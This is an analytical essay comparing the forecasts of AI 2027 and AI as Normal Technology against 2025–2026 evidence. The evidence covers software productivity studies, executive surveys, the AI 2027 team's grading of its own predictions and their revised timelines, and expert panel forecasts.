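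Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases makes AI look a little less effective than it is. The 180% includes commits by agents that work without supervision, but the study couldn't isolate those agents' effect on releases. Without them, commits rose by about 140%. The data on individual developers also end in December 2025, and a release can take months to finish, so some of the gain may not have appeared in the data yet.

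Since mid-2025, developers have published more new apps in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them. The extra apps may be bad, or people may not have found them. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they exclude software that companies write for themselves.

The two studies differ on why the gains grow over time, which matters for the adoption lag. At the company, AI raised a developer's output by about 12% in the first month, and the rest of the gain came with continued use. The researchers think practice is a likely reason, though they can't rule out that better models contributed. If practice is the reason, every new firm will need months to catch up, however good the model it starts with.

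Demirer and colleagues attribute more of the effect to the models. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the effect levelled off for months and then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which gradual learning doesn't easily explain. If they are right, firms that adopt late should get much of the benefit quickly.

### Why programmers still have jobs

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". They argue that AI compresses the middle layer, which in software is writing the code, but that more capable models alone won't automate the other two. They consider software a hard test of their view because few regulations protect programmers' jobs. If AI hasn't caused mass layoffs there, they reason, most other professions should be safer still.

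They dismiss some well-known layoffs as "AI washing", or blaming AI for cuts that have other causes. One of their examples is the payments company Block, which announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026 and said AI made smaller teams possible.

The sandwich would predict the drop between commits and releases. It also fits the company where pull requests per developer doubled. The total number of pull requests there tripled, which suggests that about 50% more people were submitting code, including managers who had gone back to programming.

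The review figures fit less well, because checking code belongs to the top slice of the sandwich and the company handed much of it to AI within months. Seldo, a web developer, assumes in *We are all Product Engineers now* (2026) that this will continue. The essay argues that agents are mediocre at testing and deploying software, but that nothing about those jobs will keep them that way. Humans would be left with working out what people actually want. Seldo had found in July that the market for junior programmers had collapsed while the market for senior ones was growing, so steady overall employment can hide a lot of hardship among people starting out.

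The most obvious evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of slow change is employers' spending on AI coding tools. Revenue from Claude Code doubled in the first weeks of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1*, and PitchBook (2026) put it at $2.5 billion a year. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose from $42 to $856 in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

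The company paid roughly $45 for each additional pull request, not counting the time people spent reviewing it. An engineer's time costs far more than that, so the company had good reason to keep buying the tool, which it bought for its programmers to use. Fast revenue growth therefore shows that AI is valuable to programmers and that they adopted it quickly, but not that firms are replacing them. The quick adoption counts against a forecast that AI will take decades to spread, at least in this industry.

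### Outside software

The best large study of the wider economy in 2026 is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

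They predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. The productivity gain amounts to less than half a per cent a year. Employees, however, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

If AI saves 2% of working hours, an executive could easily miss it among price changes, staff turnover and bad weather. For most of the three years, the available models were also much weaker than today's. The survey is good evidence against large effects by early 2026, but it can't rule out small ones. Quality Digest describes a St. Louis Fed analysis that found hints of small effects in 2025, when American output rose while employment barely changed, though many other things could have caused that.

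People who frequently use AI at work told Gallup that they spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). For example, a sales manager might draft a proposal in ten minutes with AI but still need three meetings to agree on the price.

Bick and colleagues' survey found that many workers use AI for a task while others doing very similar work don't, so the limits of what AI can do can't fully explain why more people don't use it at work. Those who don't use it may distrust the results, work for a firm that forbids it, or never have got round to trying it. The survey doesn't show how much each reason matters.

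Unreliable output also slows down those who do use AI, because somebody has to check it. At the software company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to approval, even after allowing for their size. Mistakes in software are also relatively easy to fix, since a programmer can run tests and undo a bad change. Checking could use up more of the time that AI saves in a hospital, where a nurse can't undo a wrong dose.

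### The comparison with computers

The share of workers who use generative AI on the job reached about 44% in a third of the time personal computers took, according to Harvard University's tracker. AI took about three and a half years, counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and computers took more than ten.

This is a fairer comparison than setting AI's user numbers against the forty years electricity took to transform factories, because the forty years measure how long the benefits took to arrive. But Narayanan and Kapoor's point that computers were expensive still applies.

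Computers also took a long time to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. As with electricity, the gains came later, after firms had reorganised. If that took about twenty years for computers, and AI is three times as fast at this stage too, AI would take about seven. Nobody knows whether the ratio carries over, but seven years would fall between the months forecast in *AI 2027* and the decades forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*.

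### Testing the adoption lag

The adoption figures so far fit both forecasts, but the forecasts soon predict different levels of adoption. In *AI 2027*, AI does a quarter of 2024's remote-work jobs by October 2027, a change that surveys like these should clearly show. If workers are still using AI for 5–10% of their hours by then, and executives still see little effect, the scenario's forecast of rapid adoption will have been wrong.

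Data on adoption and output would not show what is happening inside a lab. In the Census survey, Anthropic counts as one firm that uses AI, and so does a florist that uses a chatbot to write captions. The surveys also can't cover models that a lab hasn't released, however much its own researchers use them.

The software studies are closer to the lab's situation, because much of AI research is programming. But a lab's training code doesn't need to attract customers in an app store, and its users work near the people who wrote it. The lab can therefore avoid some of the losses between writing code and getting people to use it. A shortage of research judgment could still slow the lab's progress.

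## How the forecasts have scored

By December 2026, both forecasts were twenty months old, old enough that some of their predictions could have failed. *AI 2027* is easier to score because it contains many numerical predictions for specific dates.

### AI 2027's marks for 2025

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the *AI 2027* team scored its own forecasts (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). It gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress". If the scenario had a figure rising by ten points over some period and it rose by five, the pace was 0.5. Overall, the team found that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

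| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |
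| Leader's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The team's score for time horizons depends on which curve is used for comparison. The graph it originally published contained an error. The real trend moved at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in that graph, and at 1.04 times the pace of a curve the team's model actually produced.

The overall figure also depends on how you average. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, where the scenario did well, and weighting all fifteen equally gives a mean of 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead, because they care more about what models can do than about the number of chips, and got 58–66%. Choosing the harsher method counts in their favour, since they were marking themselves.

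They converted the pace into a date by lengthening the scenario's timeline in proportion. The takeoff in *AI 2027* begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027, and reach superintelligence in mid-2029. They also expected growth in chips and staff to slow, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This method assumes that if revenue and benchmark scores run at 65% of the predicted pace, self-improvement will too.

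A note added in July 2026 put the pace at about 75%, based on newer data. Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90% in August, but by then they had dropped the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including the bad miss on SWE-bench. Some of the improvement may therefore come from changing what they counted. Revenue, however, ran well ahead of the scenario. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

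The scenario's worst misses were about people and governments. In the scenario, China has consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026, but the team found no sign of that. The biggest numerical error was in how much the public would be thinking about AI, though the team wondered whether it had picked a poor survey to measure this.

### The research speed-up lagged behind

Critics of the February grading pointed to its finding that AI's uplift to software research, which drives the whole takeoff, had grown at only 17% of the predicted pace.

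Most of that gap came from a wrong starting estimate. The AI Futures Project says *AI 2027* overestimated uplift in early 2025 because METR hadn't yet published the trial in which AI slowed developers down. The project later estimated that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year.

Suppose you think a tree is three metres tall and predict that it will reach four metres in a year. It is really two metres tall, and a year later it measures 3.1 metres. The tree has grown 1.1 metres, slightly more than the one metre you predicted, but measured from your mistaken estimate of three metres, it has grown only 0.1 metres, or 10% of the growth you predicted.

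The 17% figure didn't mean that uplift was growing at a sixth of the expected speed. But the critics were right to single it out, because the AI 2027 scenario can't happen unless AI speeds up research, while revenue and benchmark scores can stay on schedule without any takeoff. Nobody can observe uplift directly, so the prediction and the grade were both educated guesses.

### How the dates moved

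The *AI 2027* team moved its forecasts later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. It also changed which milestone it was forecasting. By AGI, the team means AI that matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. The Automated Coder is an easier milestone, reached when the leading lab would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Between the two is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached roughly when a lab would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The table gives median dates, except for November 2026, when the team said only that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

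| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Third forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Larsen: 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 | Larsen: 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | – |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Halstead: January 2029 |
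| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | Halstead: 2027 |

Part of the move to later dates came from corrections to the models. In May 2025, a month after publication, the AI Futures Project revised its two models of when a superhuman coder would arrive, which moved Lifland's median from 2027 to 2029 in one and from 2028 to 2030 in the other. According to the project's history of its forecasts, those corrections and METR's trial led Lifland to move his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July.

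Coding agents then improved faster than the team expected. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo estimated that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 months and Lifland estimated every 4.5, both down from 5.5. Kokotajlo had thought that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people three years. He cut the task length to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

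In August, Lifland and colleagues forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive using three methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, and all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three himself, and within three months the team had discarded its forecasts.

### The November revision

METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted the change. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from it, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario on the measure that had lagged furthest behind in February. Their most aggressive model had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance. Some of the reversal must reflect better AI models, but some may come from replacing the team's own guess with an estimate based on METR's.

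The team then extrapolated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research done by AI gives late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from keeping only the simulated histories in which the speed-up reached 1.7 by November. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moves the date later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly between the two months in the histories that remain.

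Before the revision, Kokotajlo had given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's two dates in the table, 2035 and 2027, aren't directly comparable because the first is for AGI and the second is for an easier milestone. His view of AGI also changed a lot. His median was 2035 in January, and by November the team's estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

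The agreement among the methods is less impressive than it seems, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. If METR's figure is too high, or if Anthropic had an unusually good year, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people are overreacting, but thinks people who paid attention to what the labs were saying should have changed their minds months earlier.

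The new forecast may also be impossible to score. Since August the team has forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically possible. If labs or governments deliberately slow development down in 2027, a year without a Superhuman AI Researcher won't show that the team was wrong.

### The predictions both teams signed

In their joint statement in Asterisk, the two teams expected most existing benchmarks to saturate within a few years, meaning that AI would match or beat human experts on them. They thought every capability benchmark in the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 technical reports, and even the ARC-AGI tests, might saturate by 2027 or 2028.

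That prediction is doing well. According to Todd, AI's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026. AI has also reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, though not in the standard setup. But the teams only called full saturation "possible", so they wouldn't have been proved wrong if a benchmark had remained unsaturated until 2029.

They also said that none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. It is too early to score this forecast, and it is worded so that almost no outcome could prove it wrong. AI still fails at ordinary work in 2026. Epoch AI found that none of six models met its standard for an employee. The *AI 2027* team thinks AI will plausibly overcome such failures within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and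 Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

The third prediction has failed, at least in mathematics. Both teams expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). Even if people chose the problem, the solution still counts as the AI's discovery, just as a graduate student gets credit for solving a problem that a supervisor picked. A defender of the prediction could also object that mathematics isn't science, and AI hasn't shown the same independence in fields where new results need laboratory experiments.

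Another shared claim was that AI wouldn't be able to work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. The AI system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture found the proof on the third day of its run. The claim didn't include a threshold, so it is unclear whether three days counts as a long period.

The teams expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that people would still do most jobs early that year. At the end of 2026, strong AGI had not arrived and people still did most jobs, but the *AI 2027* team no longer seems to expect this to last.

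### Marking AI as Normal Technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published no probabilities and few dates, so marking them as strictly leaves a lot of blanks:

| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will transform the economy over decades | Too long-range to mark; most executives still report no effect |
| Humans will outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least 50 years | Too long-range to mark |
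| High benchmark scores won't mean that AI can do the job | Right so far |
| AI won't replace software engineers | Right so far overall, though the market for junior programmers has collapsed |
| AI can't do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests | Testable now, but "much better" needs a number |
| The AI community is nowhere close to recursive self-improvement (September 2025) | Too loose to call false, but it has aged badly |

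The last statement deserves the most scrutiny because it concerns the main dispute. Within fourteen months of it, METR estimated that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled. People still ran the research there, but "nowhere close" seems a poor description of a lab where AI leads a quarter of it.

*AI as Normal Technology* predicted that benchmark scores would rise faster than AI's usefulness, and of its predictions this one has held up best. Scores rose faster than almost anyone expected, while most executives saw no change in productivity or employment. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also expected a gap, but a smaller one, so the result is only modest evidence against their scenario.

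Narayanan and Kapoor accepted only one clear test: whether someone builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade of the joint statement. That decade ends in late 2035.

### What panels of forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

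In an early round in 2025, the panel considered a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks and independently develops cures for cancer. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the average expert thought 23% of the panellists would choose this scenario as the closest match to reality, and 28% would choose the slow one. People often misquote these figures as the probabilities of rapid and slow progress. Someone certain that 2030 would bring moderate progress could give the same answer if they expected the panel to disagree about how to describe that progress.

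The newest survey, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial AI system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast for the year is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047.

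The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance assuming it does happen this century must reach 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the experts' 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall median is roughly 2057. Even allowing for different definitions, this is about three decades later than the *AI 2027* team expected as of November.

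The panel's experts also gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as a "technology of the century" such as electricity, which Narayanan and Kapoor also compare it to. They gave 24% to a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and 11% to something comparable to the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question nine months earlier, both groups now expected a bigger impact, and the superforecasters had raised their forecasts more.

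These panels have expected capabilities to advance too slowly. In the spring survey, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than a thousand AI researchers were even further off, with a median forecast of about 2054 for solving such a problem.

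Todd's comparison suggests that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. They correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### If research did speed up

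METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) was a smaller survey about what would follow from faster AI research. In it, 8 people with experience in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that the pace of progress would triple, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

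METR then asked the superforecasters and experts to suppose that AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. Supposing success on day-long tasks barely changed anyone's forecast, because many already expected it. Most of the disagreement about research was therefore about whether AI would manage the longer projects.

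The groups disagreed much more about the outside world. METR asked about four extreme events, including energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median forecasts were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The gap remained even when METR told them to assume that progress was three or ten times as fast. The superforecasters pointed to physical and technical barriers and to human intervention, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

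The sample was only eighteen people, and METR warns that the experts were not representative and that some participants seem to have understood the questions differently. A doubling at Anthropic doesn't settle the tripling question. The last two-year period that could count starts in January 2027.

### What a good record can show

A forecaster gains little over a rival by correctly predicting something they both expected. If both teams had given a 90% chance that AI would have no large effect on GDP by late 2026, and that proved correct, both would score well. Anyone who found them equally credible before should still find them equally credible.

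A prediction that both teams got wrong can be more informative. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agreed "only barely" that AI would be limited in early 2029, while Narayanan and Kapoor agreed without much hesitation. The teams published no probabilities, but if the first had given a 40% chance of AI making independent discoveries by then and the second 10%, the mathematical results would be four times as likely on the first view as on the second.

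Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores don't establish what the scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to be far away, because they consider the scores weak evidence about it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold roughly this view, so they could predict every score correctly and still be wrong about self-improvement.

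*AI 2027* has a similar problem. Its predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends, and the takeoff comes afterwards. A good record on the early predictions shows that the team reads trends well, but the takeoff forecast depends on what happens when AI takes over the research, which nobody has yet observed.

Skill at forecasting technology may not carry over to politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario correctly predicted that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves and then become agents, but most of its political and cultural predictions were wrong. The wrong predictions about China and public attention in *AI 2027* fit the same pattern. Whether a lab withholds an automated researcher will depend on its investors, its rivals and the government as well as on the model,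 so even an excellent record of forecasting capabilities is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict that choice.
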